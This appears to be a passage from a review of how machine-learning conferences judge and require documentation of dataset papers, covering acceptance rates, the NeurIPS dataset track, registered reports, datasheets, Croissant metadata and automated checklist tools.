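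The reforms may explain this, but the results for short papers give some reason for doubt. The organisers made similar efforts to help short papers by warning reviewers not to expect too much of them, changing the definition of soundness on the review form and setting separate acceptance targets. Short papers still had a main-conference acceptance rate of 16.53%, against 23.50% for long ones. If instructions did so little for short papers, they may not have helped dataset papers much either, and reviewers may never have been as hostile to datasets as the complaints suggested. However, matching reviewers to the type of contribution could have worked better than instructions.

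Acceptance rates may also depend on which papers authors choose to submit. If researchers expect reviewers to be harsh with datasets, they will submit only their best ones, and the acceptance rate could look normal even though reviewers were applying a higher standard. The best test would be to compare different reviewers of the same paper. If reviewers who had asked for data resources gave a dataset paper higher scores than reviewers who hadn't, the paper's quality couldn't explain the difference.

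Rogers co-wrote both the 2020 complaint and the 2023 report, in which she and her co-chairs say they were "pleasantly surprised" by some of the results. Organisers have an interest in showing that their reforms worked, but she and her co-chairs published the raw rates, which don't support her earlier claim that reviewers routinely reject resource papers.

### Other conferences and later years

Comparable figures for the big general conferences are hard to find. ICLR (2026) reports acceptance rates for submissions of every kind combined. Jung and colleagues used records of 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to study how acceptance varied with disagreement between reviewers, the speed of authors' replies, the posting of preprints and the quality of the English. They did not study how it varied with the type of contribution.

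ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers, so a researcher could fairly easily test whether a well-made dataset needs higher marks than a well-made method to be accepted. The researcher would sort a few thousand submissions by type of contribution and compare papers that reviewers had marked similarly for soundness. Unlike the ACL figures, this comparison would cover the years both before and after Hutchinson and colleagues' claim.

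CVPR would be a more interesting case, because computer vision depends so heavily on a few famous datasets.

### Whether dataset papers rarely got through

At the ACL conferences, papers with new data were at a modest disadvantage in 2020 and 2021, for reasons nobody has established. In 2023, papers offering a data resource did slightly better than papers without one. The claim that dataset papers are rarely accepted therefore looks wrong for these conferences from 2020 onwards, except in the sense that every selective conference rejects most submissions.

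The assertion may have been true of the same conferences before 2020. Several experienced people thought so, and the organisers of EMNLP 2020 warned their reviewers about the problem. But all of this is testimony, and people remember an insulting rejection for longer than a routine acceptance. Even testimony is scarce for NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR in those years, so a claim about top-tier venues in general went well beyond its evidence.

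Authors may still leave out details about their datasets because they expect reviewers to look down on dataset papers. A team that expects this will present its dataset in a paper about a model, even if the expectation is wrong. At ACL 2023, the team would have gained very little by doing so. The acceptance rates for data resources inside and outside the dataset track differed by about one percentage point, and a paper in the dataset track could have spent all eight of its pages on the data.

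## Separate tracks and other venues for dataset papers

In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers agreed that their conference had a problem with dataset papers. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, reported that the conference accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on proposing a new dataset, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. NeurIPS accepted 1,899 papers in total in 2020, according to *nips statistics*, an unofficial table from Paper Copilot.

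Vanschoren and Yeung counted only accepted papers, so their figure doesn't show whether reviewers were rejecting datasets or researchers had stopped submitting them. If dataset papers were accepted at the overall 2020 rate of 20%, five acceptances would have come from only 25 of the 9,467 submissions.

They partly blamed publishing and reviewing rules that suited algorithms better than data. They also wrote that state-of-the-art results on a few popular datasets helped papers get accepted, while work on lesser-known, realistic data was harder to publish. This diagnosis isn't independent of the earlier criticism, since the announcement cites Paullada and colleagues and Sambasivan and colleagues, and thanks Emily Denton, who co-wrote the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues.

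### What the new track changed

NeurIPS usually uses double-blind review, but the new track required single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are, because authors can't always move a dataset to an anonymous website.

Authors also had to submit a full account of how they had collected and organised the data, what it contained, how people should use it and how they would maintain it. They could use any format, including a datasheet. Reviewers judged submissions by criteria designed for datasets and benchmarks, such as the quality of the documentation and whether the data would remain available.

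The track was open to audits of existing datasets, and to papers about good ways of collecting data even if the authors couldn't share the data. A company with private data could therefore publish a paper on how it had built its dataset, which the main track gave it little reason to write.

NeurIPS initially published the accepted papers in separate proceedings, next to the main ones on its website.

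### How much of the growth was suppressed supply

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. Vanschoren and Yeung roughly estimate that 55% of the accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both. That makes about 140 papers with new datasets, compared with fewer than five a year before.

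The field can't have grown that much in a year. The track's two deadlines were in June and August of the year NeurIPS announced it, so many of the datasets were probably already under way. Their builders might otherwise have sent them to another conference or a journal, or put them in a methods paper. The jump therefore shows that NeurIPS had been missing dataset papers, but it doesn't show that 140 datasets would otherwise have gone unpublished.

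The track's later figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

| Year | Submissions to the dataset track | Acceptance rate | Submissions to the main track | Acceptance rate | Dataset track's share of submissions to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 987 | – | 12,345 | 26.1% | 7.4% |
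| 2024 | 1,820 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% | 10.4% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | 21,575 | 24.5% | 8.5% |

(A dash means that the chairs' report gives no rate.)

Between 2021 and 2025, submissions to the NeurIPS dataset track roughly quadrupled, while submissions to the main track more than doubled. If the dataset track had grown only as fast as the main track, it would have received about 1,145 submissions in 2025, so the general growth of NeurIPS accounts for roughly 660 of the dataset track's 1,511 extra submissions.

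Some of the other 850 or so papers would not have been written in 2019 even if reviewers had been friendlier to dataset work. Language models have since created a large new demand for benchmarks, and NeurIPS noted an increased focus on evaluating these models among the papers the track accepted in 2025.

Submissions to the track grew by 10% in 2025, while main-track submissions grew by 38%, so the track's share fell. The chairs see the slower growth as a sign that the track is maturing. Any backlog of unpublished datasets may have run out by then, or the track's stricter rules may have discouraged some people from submitting.

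NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published the number of submissions or acceptances for 2026. The number of submissions may be less informative than before, because language models have made papers quicker to write. NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 996 submissions to the track from each of 2025 and 2026. The share with a score of at least 50% rose from 5.6% to 43.7%.

### Alignment with the main track

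In 2021, the dataset track's first year, a paper submitted to it was much more likely to be accepted than one submitted to the main track. By 2024 the two acceptance rates were almost the same, which the chairs describe as a first step towards alignment. At the 2021 rate, the dataset track would have accepted about 650 papers in 2024 instead of about 460.

In 2025 the chairs also worked with the main track to recruit reviewers and area chairs, adopted most of its reviewing procedures, and based their call for papers on the main track's. Authors could still choose single-blind review. The chairs wanted datasets and benchmarks to meet the same standards as other NeurIPS papers, particularly since many papers on benchmarks and evaluation could fit either track.

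The chairs think dataset papers tend to get higher and more closely grouped scores than main-track papers. They say this is because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a method, and because its value is a matter of opinion, since a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. Area chairs then struggle to choose between two papers with the same average score, so the track had senior area chairs rank the papers in their batches and justify in writing any paper ranked below the track's average score of 4.25 out of 6.

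Errors in datasets may seem rare partly because reviewers don't look hard enough for them. The BookCorpus paper gave the wrong number of books, which anyone could have discovered by counting the distinct files. After the 2025 decisions, NeurIPS surveyed the track's reviewers, and 11% of the 155 who replied had judged datasets only from the papers. The share among all 2,680 reviewers may be higher, because the most conscientious ones were probably the most likely to reply.

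The chairs also want accepted papers to meet standards for "impact and scientific relevance", which they hope to describe better in future. This could make documentation worse, because if reviewers mainly reward a dataset for being important, its authors will gain more from using a page to argue that it matters than to explain how they chose its contents.

### Why datasets now need an evaluation

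In 2026 the Datasets and Benchmarks Track became the Evaluations and Datasets Track. NeurIPS (2026) justified the change by arguing that conclusions about models often depend as much on what researchers measure, and under what assumptions, as on how the models are designed. Researchers who disagree about results have often used different evaluations. The organisers therefore wanted to treat evaluation as a research subject in itself and attract evaluation work that had previously gone to the main track.

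A dataset submitted to the track now has to support what the organisers call evaluative claims, or claims about how well a system performs. A team that has recorded and labelled a million birdsongs might explain that the recordings test whether a program can identify species in a noisy forest, that the test assumes the experts' labels are right, and that it covers only European birds. If the team only described and released the recordings, its paper would probably be out of scope. The organisers give the example of a large dataset with no stated problem to address, which reviewers would lack a sufficient basis to judge. NeurIPS (2026) also tells reviewers that "Datasets-as-endpoints don't meet the bar on their own."

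Authors who submit a training dataset must also demonstrate that it improves performance, robustness, fairness or another measurable outcome, according to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2026). Claiming that the data has the "potential" to do so isn't enough. The FAQ lists the original ImageNet paper as an example that belongs in the track, because its authors demonstrated the dataset's value in three tasks.

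The new scope leaves less room for dataset papers. Some collections are valuable because people can use them in many ways, most of which their builders can't predict. A team that collects texts in a language with few digital resources may have no established task on which to show an improvement. The track accepts datasets that open up new problems, but the team would have to define the problem and explain how to measure success, as well as collect the texts.

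Authors also need experiments to show that training data is valuable. A small group may not be able to afford convincing ones, and the experiments have to share nine pages with the description of the data, a competition for space that the track was supposed to remove.

However, the organisers also ask authors to state a dataset's purpose, assumptions and limits, which are among the details that papers most often leave out. The rules could also improve benchmarks, since Bean and colleagues found that barely half of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of validity. The organisers' case is therefore strong for test data but weaker for general collections, where a careful account of the sources and filters may help later users more than one successful experiment.

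The renaming may have little practical effect because most authors were already connecting their datasets to evaluations. NeurIPS reports that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, whereas in 2021 more than half introduced datasets alone. The two counts may use different definitions, but they suggest that the renaming partly reflects a change that had already happened. Vanschoren, who helped launch the track, is also one of its five chairs in 2026, so the renaming doesn't look like a takeover by people who don't care about data.

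Double-blind review is now the default, although authors can still ask for single-blind review if they can't fully anonymise their dataset. The default makes submission harder for people whose data is difficult to anonymise, but reviewers who know the authors' names may favour famous institutions. *Towards better interdisciplinary science* (Derczynski and Bender, 2021) cites several studies that found such favouritism. It could be especially harmful for datasets, because a few institutions already supply most of the popular ones.

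### Whether a separate track helps

The best argument for separation is that a general conference can't easily judge datasets properly under rules written for algorithms. Main-track reviewers can reasonably expect a new method, but a dataset track can give its reviewers different criteria. For example, NeurIPS (2026) states in its call for papers that dataset-track submissions need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work.

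A track also gives researchers a publication that hiring committees will recognise. NeurIPS now publishes the track's papers in the same proceedings as main-track papers, which removes the most visible difference in status.

Authors may still worry about status. The first question in the track's FAQ is whether accepted papers will appear in "exactly the same proceedings" as main-track papers. In 2025 the chairs wrote that they intended to "elevate" the track to the standards of the main conference, which suggests that not everybody considered the two equal. Neither detail proves that researchers value these papers less. Researchers could test this by showing hiring committees CVs that differ only in the track of one paper.

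Organisers of a dataset track have to decide whether to align its standards with the main track's. People may assume that separate standards are lower, but adopting the main track's standards may bring back the bias the dataset track was meant to avoid.

The 2025 survey provides some evidence of this. Of the 851 authors who replied, 58% agreed that the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, and 15% saw little effect. Another 25% said that review quality needed to improve. Some of them complained that reviewers cared more about methodological novelty than real-world impact, while others mentioned AI-generated feedback or reviewers who hardly took part in the discussion. NeurIPS doesn't report how many authors made each complaint, so at most about 210 people complained about novelty, and perhaps far fewer. The survey went out after authors had learned the decisions, and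 people with rejected papers tend to think less of their reviewers. Even so, some authors were making the same complaint that NeurIPS had created the track to address.

The more serious objection is that a separate track doesn't change how methods papers describe their data. Under the track's guidance, authors choose a track by their main contribution, so a team with a better architecture and a new evaluation should submit to the main track. A team that builds a dataset to train its new model will presumably do the same, and can describe the data as briefly as before. Main-track reviewers may even become less demanding about data descriptions if they come to see them as the other track's responsibility.

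A separate dataset track could help these teams if they described the dataset at full length in one paper and cited it in another about the model. Some groups probably do this, and it would solve the problem of space. But a few thousand labelled sentences are unlikely to get into the track by themselves, and secret data can't get in because reviewers must have access to a new dataset. OpenAI could not have submitted a paper introducing CLIP's training data without giving reviewers the 400 million image-text pairs.

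Better descriptions of small or private datasets in methods papers would therefore have to come from the main track's own reviewers and rules.

### Different forms for different papers

In 2018, COLING, an international conference on computational linguistics, tried to give dataset papers suitable criteria without separating them from other papers. Derczynski and Bender, the programme chairs, suspected that using one review form for every paper made it harder to accept anything but the dominant type. They created six paper types, each with its own form. Authors chose the type, and the chairs didn't overrule them even when they disagreed. A paper's topic, not its type, determined which group of reviewers received it.

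| Type of paper | Submissions | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering experiment | 657 | 2.86 | 37.94% |
| Computer-assisted linguistic analysis | 163 | 2.85 | 33.33% |
| Resource | 106 | 2.76 | 32.32% |
| Reproduction | 35 | 2.92 | 48.57% |
| Position | 31 | 2.41 | 32.00% |
| Survey | 25 | 2.93 | 54.55% |
| All | 1,017 | – | 37.27% |

Resource papers were accepted slightly less often than average. Their acceptance rate was 32.32%, which corresponds to 32 of 99 papers. At the overall rate, 37 would have been accepted, and a difference of five could easily be chance. Both rates exclude withdrawn papers.

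Most of the evidence that reviewers rejected datasets before 2020 is testimony, but these figures are a count from 2018. COLING accepted about one resource paper in three that year, so acceptance was not rare there. The figures don't settle what happened at ACL or NeurIPS, because COLING had designed a review form specially for these papers.

It is also unclear whether the forms made a difference, since Derczynski and Bender don't give acceptance rates from earlier years. Of 434 authors who answered a survey, 91.0% thought paper types were a good idea, but only 78.8% had found it clear which type suited their paper. Of the 128 reviewers who answered, only 29.7% thought the forms were better than usual for judging each type, and 57% thought they were about the same.

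The forms could also affect what authors wrote, because the chairs published them in advance. One researcher, Ron Artstein, suggested that authors might shape their papers to fit the forms, and Derczynski and Bender considered this an advantage. They used it to encourage openness by reserving the top reproducibility score for papers whose code and data were submitted for review. A promise to release them later earned the second-worst score. Around a third of the published papers came with full code. Authors lost marks for leaving something out, and a similar incentive could improve descriptions of data.

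COLING 2020 kept four of the types, including resource papers, and the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology* (NEJLT), with which Derczynski and Bender are associated, adopted all six. In 2026 NeurIPS did something similar within its separate track. Authors had to choose one of eight contribution types, three of them about data, and reviewers received guidance for each. NeurIPS told reviewers to scrutinise how the data in a new dataset had been collected and curated, and to ask whether another team could rerun a benchmark from the paper.

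Neither system helps much with datasets introduced in methods papers, because each paper gets guidance for only one main type. A conference could fix this by letting authors tick "new data" as a second contribution and adding a few questions about the data to the reviewer's form. The NeurIPS dataset track already does something similar, because its data rules apply to any submission with a new dataset, whatever its main contribution. The main track could adopt the same rule without moving any papers to another track.

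### Conferences and journals for data

Language researchers have had a conference for datasets, the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), since 1998. NeurIPS opened its datasets track much later. But a specialised conference may give reviewers elsewhere an excuse to reject dataset papers, since they can tell the authors to submit to LREC instead. An LREC paper also helps a researcher's career less if hiring committees mostly count papers at ACL or NeurIPS.

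Researchers can also publish dataset papers in journals. Vanschoren and Yeung considered *Scientific Data* and similar journals when they proposed their track, but thought they tended to concentrate on the data and neglect its relation to machine learning. The *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research*, a newer sister journal of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, is meant for work on data in machine learning.

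Journals don't have to review a whole year's papers in one round, so authors can revise a poor dataset description before acceptance. Even so, Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that papers in two data journals usually included less information about limits, maintenance and annotation than papers in the NeurIPS track.

Dataset journals also have less access to the NeurIPS audience. In 2026, NeurIPS invited journal papers for presentation from two machine-learning journals and the *Annals of Statistics*. The scheme is meant to connect machine learning with statistics, which explains why it includes no dataset journal, but adding one would be an easy way to give careful data work more attention.

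### Reviewing a dataset before anyone builds it

Reviewers at all these venues see a dataset only after it is finished. They can object that the annotators' instructions were vague, but by then the annotation is already done. In *Resource papers as registered reports*, Van Miltenburg proposed that NEJLT review the plan for a dataset before data collection begins. Journals in other fields already use such "registered reports" for experiments.

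Authors would start with a small pilot study and then submit a plan covering what the dataset is for, what properties it should have, how they will build, store and maintain it, and how they will treat the people involved. Reviewers would ask whether the field needs the dataset and whether the method is sound and described in enough detail, and could suggest improvements. Once they were satisfied, the journal would promise to publish the final paper.

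The authors would then build the dataset and report what they had done, explaining any departure from the plan. In this second round, reviewers could criticise the reporting but no longer the method. They would check that the authors had followed the plan, marked every change and included all relevant details.

People forget or never record the reasons for their decisions, a problem that the other venues barely address. Van Miltenburg's proposal would require dataset builders to write down many of those reasons before they began. The team behind the IKEA Assembly videos, for example, would have stated its aim of filming equal numbers of men and women, and would later have had to explain why it missed that target. Authors would also have less reason to hide a dataset's faults, because admitting them could no longer prevent publication.

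Van Miltenburg mainly argued that researchers avoid building datasets because the work is expensive and may not lead to a publication. An early promise of publication would reduce that risk and let reviewers catch ethical problems while researchers could still fix them.

Van Miltenburg and two colleagues had earlier proposed registering plans for nearly all language research. Søgaard and colleagues objected that the benefits might not justify the burden, because a failed language-processing experiment usually wastes some computing and working hours, while a failed medical trial can kill people. They would limit registration to research where mistakes have serious consequences. Van Miltenburg replies that a badly planned dataset also wastes the time of volunteers and crowdworkers. His narrower proposal partly meets the objection, because planning a large annotation project badly is one of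 the more expensive mistakes a language researcher can make.

Annotation also rarely goes to plan. Dataset builders try out their guidelines, find cases they hadn't thought of and revise the guidelines, often several times. Van Miltenburg replies that a pilot would settle most of the important questions, and that authors could report small changes afterwards and ask the editor about large ones. He leaves open whether the journal should publish the plan immediately and whether the second review should be anonymous.

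The proposal probably suits large, slow projects best. A researcher who needs a paper every two months won't wait for reviewers before starting to label data, and van Miltenburg himself expects researchers running small studies not to bother. A plan also can't record decisions that nobody notices making, such as the rounding error that left MNIST's digits off centre. It is unclear whether NEJLT or any other venue has adopted registered reports for datasets.

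## Documentation templates, checklists and required metadata

Apart from registered reports, most efforts to improve dataset descriptions rely on forms that dataset builders fill in themselves. Researchers have proposed voluntary templates since 2018, and NeurIPS now rejects some dataset papers that lack certain information. The forms differ a lot in which design decisions they cover.

### Templates for dataset builders

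Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for datasets of text or speech. In a data statement, the dataset's builders explain which texts they chose and why, then describe the people who wrote or spoke them and the people who annotated them. Somebody who wanted to use a hate-speech classifier on Scottish tweets, for example, could check whether any of the annotators understood Scots. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* reports that recent papers at major conferences still describe annotators sparsely and inconsistently.

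The datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in the same year, covers more of the process. It has questions about why the builders made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Builders answer in their own words, so they can explain an unusual decision fully, but they can also write just "standard cleaning". *Datasheets Aren't Enough* criticises datasheets for having no scoring scheme, which leaves each reader to decide whether an answer is good enough.

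Hutchinson and colleagues divide the job into five documents, which builders write at different stages of the work.

| Document | Questions for the builders |
|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Does anybody need this data, and for what? What properties should it have? |
| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? How will the new one meet the requirements, and with what trade-offs? |
| Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? What did it not foresee? |
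| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? |
| Maintenance plan | How will people find and fix errors and out-of-date data? |

Separating requirements from design is a practice from software engineering. Written requirements make testing easier. If a team writes that its recordings must cover five dialects of Spanish, a tester can check whether they do. Hutchinson and colleagues add that a requirement may be unclear if nobody can turn it into a pass-or-fail test.

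The diary is probably the most useful of the five for preventing underspecified decisions, because builders write it while they still remember their reasons. Hutchinson and colleagues compare it to code comments. They suggest that annotation software let people attach comments as they work, or that teams use an issue tracker that blocks each decision until someone justifies it. They argue for the documents mainly by analogy with software, so it is still unclear how well the documents work for datasets.

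### Croissant metadata and the fields NeurIPS requires

A Croissant file describes a dataset in a fixed format. Its core fields give the dataset's name, web address, licence, files and structure, so that software can find and load the data. The dataset-hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse generate these fields automatically. The core fields contain almost nothing about how the dataset was made. A Croissant file for C4 could have every core field filled in without mentioning the list of "bad" words used to filter it.

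The Responsible AI (RAI) extension covers some of what is missing. In 2026 the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track began requiring a minimal set of RAI fields for every submission with a dataset. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that knowing how a dataset was made and what it is for should reduce misuse and misleading results. NeurIPS (2026) lists eight fields in its hosting guidelines.

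| Field | What authors have to provide |
|---|---|
| Data limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses they advise against |
| Data biases | Known or suspected skews, such as groups with too few examples |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health, language or religion |
| Data use cases | What the data is meant to measure, evidence that it does, and uses nobody has validated |
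| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and any steps to reduce the harms |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset contains any |
| Source datasets | Addresses of the datasets it comes from |
| Provenance activities | How they collected, filtered and annotated the data, and who or what did the work |

Most of the design decisions belong in the last field. Authors should give the collection period, the filtering steps, the instructions to annotators, the quality checks and, where available, how much the annotators agreed. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for these fields, also has fields for the crowdwork platform, how the team screened the workers and what it paid them. If a language model did some of the work, authors should name the model, its version and the prompting strategy. These include many of the details that papers most often leave out.

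The editor's instructions describe this field as covering the "who" and the "what" of a dataset's creation, but don't require authors to explain why they chose a particular filter. The instructions for the bias field come closest, since they direct authors to explain whether any structural imbalance in their data is intentional.

### A complete form without the reason for a filter

Suppose a small team wants to test whether programs can recognise requests for help. It downloads 3,000 posts from a British gardening forum, removes the 1,000 shorter than 20 words, and pays crowdworkers to label the rest. Part of the dataset's RAI metadata might look like this.

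| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data limitations | English posts from one forum. Not suitable for other languages or for medical questions. |
| Data biases | Most members are British and over 50. |
| Synthetic data | No |
| Provenance: collection | Every post from January and February 2025, downloaded by the research team. |
| Provenance: filtering | A script removed 1,000 posts of fewer than 20 words. |
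| Provenance: annotation | Three crowdworkers labelled each post, with the majority label kept. Full instructions in the appendix. Kappa 0.81. |

This entry is better than most descriptions that researchers have surveyed. Another team could repeat the filter exactly, but couldn't tell whether to use it on a different forum, because the entry gives no reason for the filter.

Perhaps nearly all the short posts were automatic welcome messages, in which case a team working on a forum without such messages should drop the filter. Or perhaps the annotators couldn't agree on how to label short posts. The filter would then have removed the hardest examples, and a program would score higher on this dataset than on the whole forum.

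The same team's implementation diary could settle the question in two entries.

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Labelled 100 posts as a trial. Disagreed on 15 of the 33 short ones ("Blight again?") but only 3 of the 67 longer ones. |
| 5 March | Decided to remove posts under 20 words. Showing annotators the whole thread might have worked, but would have doubled the cost. |

These entries show that the high kappa results partly from the filter, and they give the next team an alternative to try. A careful author could copy the reason for the filter into the RAI metadata, which has room for it, but NeurIPS would accept the file without it. A diary also doesn't guarantee a useful answer, since the team could have written "removed short posts, as is standard".

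### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

NeurIPS first required Croissant files in 2025, when only the core fields were compulsory. NeurIPS reports that 11.9% of initial submissions lacked licence information, 4.9% lacked a description of the dataset, 3.5% lacked a web address and fewer than 1% lacked the dataset's name. Few submissions used the RAI extension.

Authors seem to have supplied mostly the metadata that software could fill in for them. More than 80% of the accepted papers used one of the four sites that generate core fields automatically. These sites can fill in a dataset's name and address, but a person has to choose the licence and think about the biases. The tool that authors used to check their files didn't catch missing RAI fields in 2025, because NeurIPS had it test only whether the file was valid, followed the Croissant format and produced records in a reasonable time. NeurIPS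 added a test for the required RAI fields for 2026.

NeurIPS also became stricter, and after the 2026 deadline it rejected without review any submission that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. Reviewers of the remaining papers received an automated report on the metadata and had to check whether the RAI fields were complete. They could let authors fix small problems later, but had to report empty or placeholder text, which could also lead to rejection. NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published how many papers it rejected for these reasons, or how complete the metadata was in the rest.

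*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a compliance figure. It searched 602 published papers about popular Hugging Face datasets for the information that belongs in each of 30 Croissant fields, 10 core and 20 RAI. The average paper contained enough information to fill 19.2 of these fields. Over 90% of papers covered use cases and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the data collection period, which NeurIPS now requests as part of the provenance field.

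In the 102 papers for which people checked the results, about 12% of the core entries and 36% of the RAI entries were missing. The figures for the other 500 papers rely on a language model's reading alone. Arda and colleagues recorded only what was in the papers, so some of the missing details may exist on the datasets' web pages. The figures also don't show how many submissions would fail the 2026 rules, which cover fewer fields.

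Metadata also has to reach people who use it. In the 2025 survey, 77% of reviewers had found the datasets easy to access, but some admitted judging them only from the papers. The automated reports were useful or very useful to 69% of reviewers, and 63% of authors thought the hosting and metadata rules improved quality standards.

These are opinions from before the RAI fields became compulsory. To test whether the rules improve descriptions, somebody could use Bhardwaj and colleagues' scheme to score papers from before and after 2026. Higher scores for data processing would be much better evidence than an increase in valid files.

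### What a methods paper has to report

The RAI rules apply to one track of one conference. Methods papers with new data mostly go to the main track, which has a general checklist instead. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions, and the conference automatically rejects papers that omit it. ACL Rolling Review has a longer checklist for papers at the ACL conferences.

| Detail about new data | NeurIPS main track | ACL Rolling Review |
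|---|---|---|
| Terms of the source, if scraped | Yes | Yes |
| Filtering and cleaning | Only through a template, if authors release the data | Yes, as part of the experimental setup |
| Training and test splits | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions to annotators | Yes, for crowdworkers and human subjects | Yes |
| Pay | Yes, for the same groups | Yes |
| How the team recruited annotators | No | Yes |
| Annotators' backgrounds | No | Yes |
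| Number of annotators and their agreement | No | No |
| Reasons for sources and filters | No | No |

The NeurIPS checklist has a gap for private data. Its question about documenting new assets, such as datasets, applies only to authors who release them, so a team that keeps its dataset private can answer "not applicable". A team that introduces a new model can satisfy the reproducibility question by giving people access to the model. OpenAI could therefore have submitted the CLIP paper under these rules without naming the source of its training data.

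The ACL checklist covers authors who "use or create" data, whether or not they release it. Authors who answer "yes" must give the section that contains the information, and those who answer "no" must justify the answer or supply the missing information. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to meet these requirements, but a justified "no" is acceptable. NeurIPS also accepts "no" with a good reason, such as proprietary code.

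NeurIPS publishes each accepted paper's checklist with the paper, so readers can at least see the answers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the same policy for EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences. An author may be less willing to report that the annotators' instructions were unavailable when the answer will be public than when only reviewers will see it.

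According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, neither ICML nor ICLR required a checklist or datasheet in 2025, even from papers about datasets. ICML may have changed its rules for 2026. Interspeech, a conference on speech processing, introduced a checklist in 2024 that covers the languages in a dataset, its total length in hours and the distribution of its labels.

The NeurIPS and ACL checklists both include a question about how authors chose their hyperparameters, the learning-algorithm settings fixed before training. ACL Rolling Review also asks for results from abandoned experiments. Neither checklist has an equivalent question about data, although the choice of a filter can affect a model's scores as much as a hyperparameter can. A conference could easily add one: "Which sources, filters and thresholds did you consider, and why did you choose the ones you used?"

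### Automated checks of documentation

Reviewers have little time to compare a checklist with a long paper, so researchers have tried to automate some of the work. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a language model examined authors' checklist answers and suggested improvements to their papers. Only authors could use it, because the organisers didn't want it to influence reviewers.

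*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes DataRubrics, a scheme for assessing dataset papers on ten points, including the source of the data, the annotators, the annotation guidelines, quality assurance, and whether the construction code is public. Assessors must give a reason for each answer and point to the relevant part of the paper. The study used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to apply the scheme to up to 100 papers a year from each of several conferences. Human experts also assessed 100 NeurIPS submissions, and a second expert checked each assessment.

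The best evidence on how the model compares with people is a recheck of 100 human answers, aided by the model's output, which found 26% of them wrong even after the second expert's check. Geiger and colleagues also found that people miss details. The recheck does not measure how often the model agrees with people, and seeing the model's answers may have swayed the recheckers towards them. The model also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as confusing human and machine annotation.

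Among the 100 NeurIPS submissions, accepted and rejected papers were about equally likely to include annotation guidelines. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* interprets this as a sign that authors follow the track's documentation policy even in papers that reviewers reject. It could equally mean that including the guidelines did little to improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

Some automated systems measure something else entirely. Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, present a system that uses a language model to judge whether somebody could reproduce a paper's results from its text. The system breaks the paper into sources, methods, experiments and results, scores each part, and checks whether they connect. A dataset's score depends on how easily an outsider can get it:

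| What the paper provides | Dataset's score |
|---|---|
| No way to obtain the dataset | 0 |
| Only a citation to an earlier paper | about 25 |
| Access on request | about 50 |
| The name of a public repository, without a direct link | about 75 |
| A working public source, such as a link | 100 |

A dataset with a link and no description therefore gets full marks, while a private dataset with ten pages of careful description gets none. The effect on a paper's overall score *R* can be large. If *S*, *P* and *O* are the average scores for sources, for methods and experiments, and for results, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* measures how well the parts connect, then

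$$R = \sqrt{(0.3\,S + 0.4\,P + 0.3\,O)\times C}$$

Suppose a paper uses one dataset, scores 0.8 for both *P* and *O*, and has a perfect connection score. With those scores unchanged, adding a link to the dataset raises *R* from 0.75 to 0.93. If the paper instead fully described how the team built the dataset, *S* would stay at zero. *P* could still rise, because the system scores preprocessing steps as methods and checks whether the paper gives their settings.

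This choice is reasonable for a system about reproducing results, since people who have the files can rerun the experiments, but it would be a poor way to enforce documentation rules. On three collections of papers, the system's scores matched human judgments about 61% of the time. Its scores were usually higher than people's, by about one step on a four-step scale, but lower for datasets. One likely reason is that people could search the web or write to the authors, while the system had only the paper.

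Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* that a social-science benchmark excludes papers without code or data. A conference that checked its papers with a tool like this would encourage authors to share data, which is valuable, but not to explain it.

### Objections to documentation rules

The most common complaint about required forms is that authors will treat them as box-ticking. Some probably do, since Magnusson and colleagues found submissions with "yes" for every item. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* warns that metadata checks can become formalities because authors write vague answers and reviewers lack the time or guidance to interpret them. Software that only checks whether a field is filled in can't prevent this.

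More specific instructions should help. NeurIPS tells authors to describe the actual distribution, for example that most annotators came from the United States, Britain and Canada and had degrees, rather than write that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". Authors can still write something vague, but a reviewer can then point to the instruction. This works only if reviewers are willing to lower a paper's score for a vague description.

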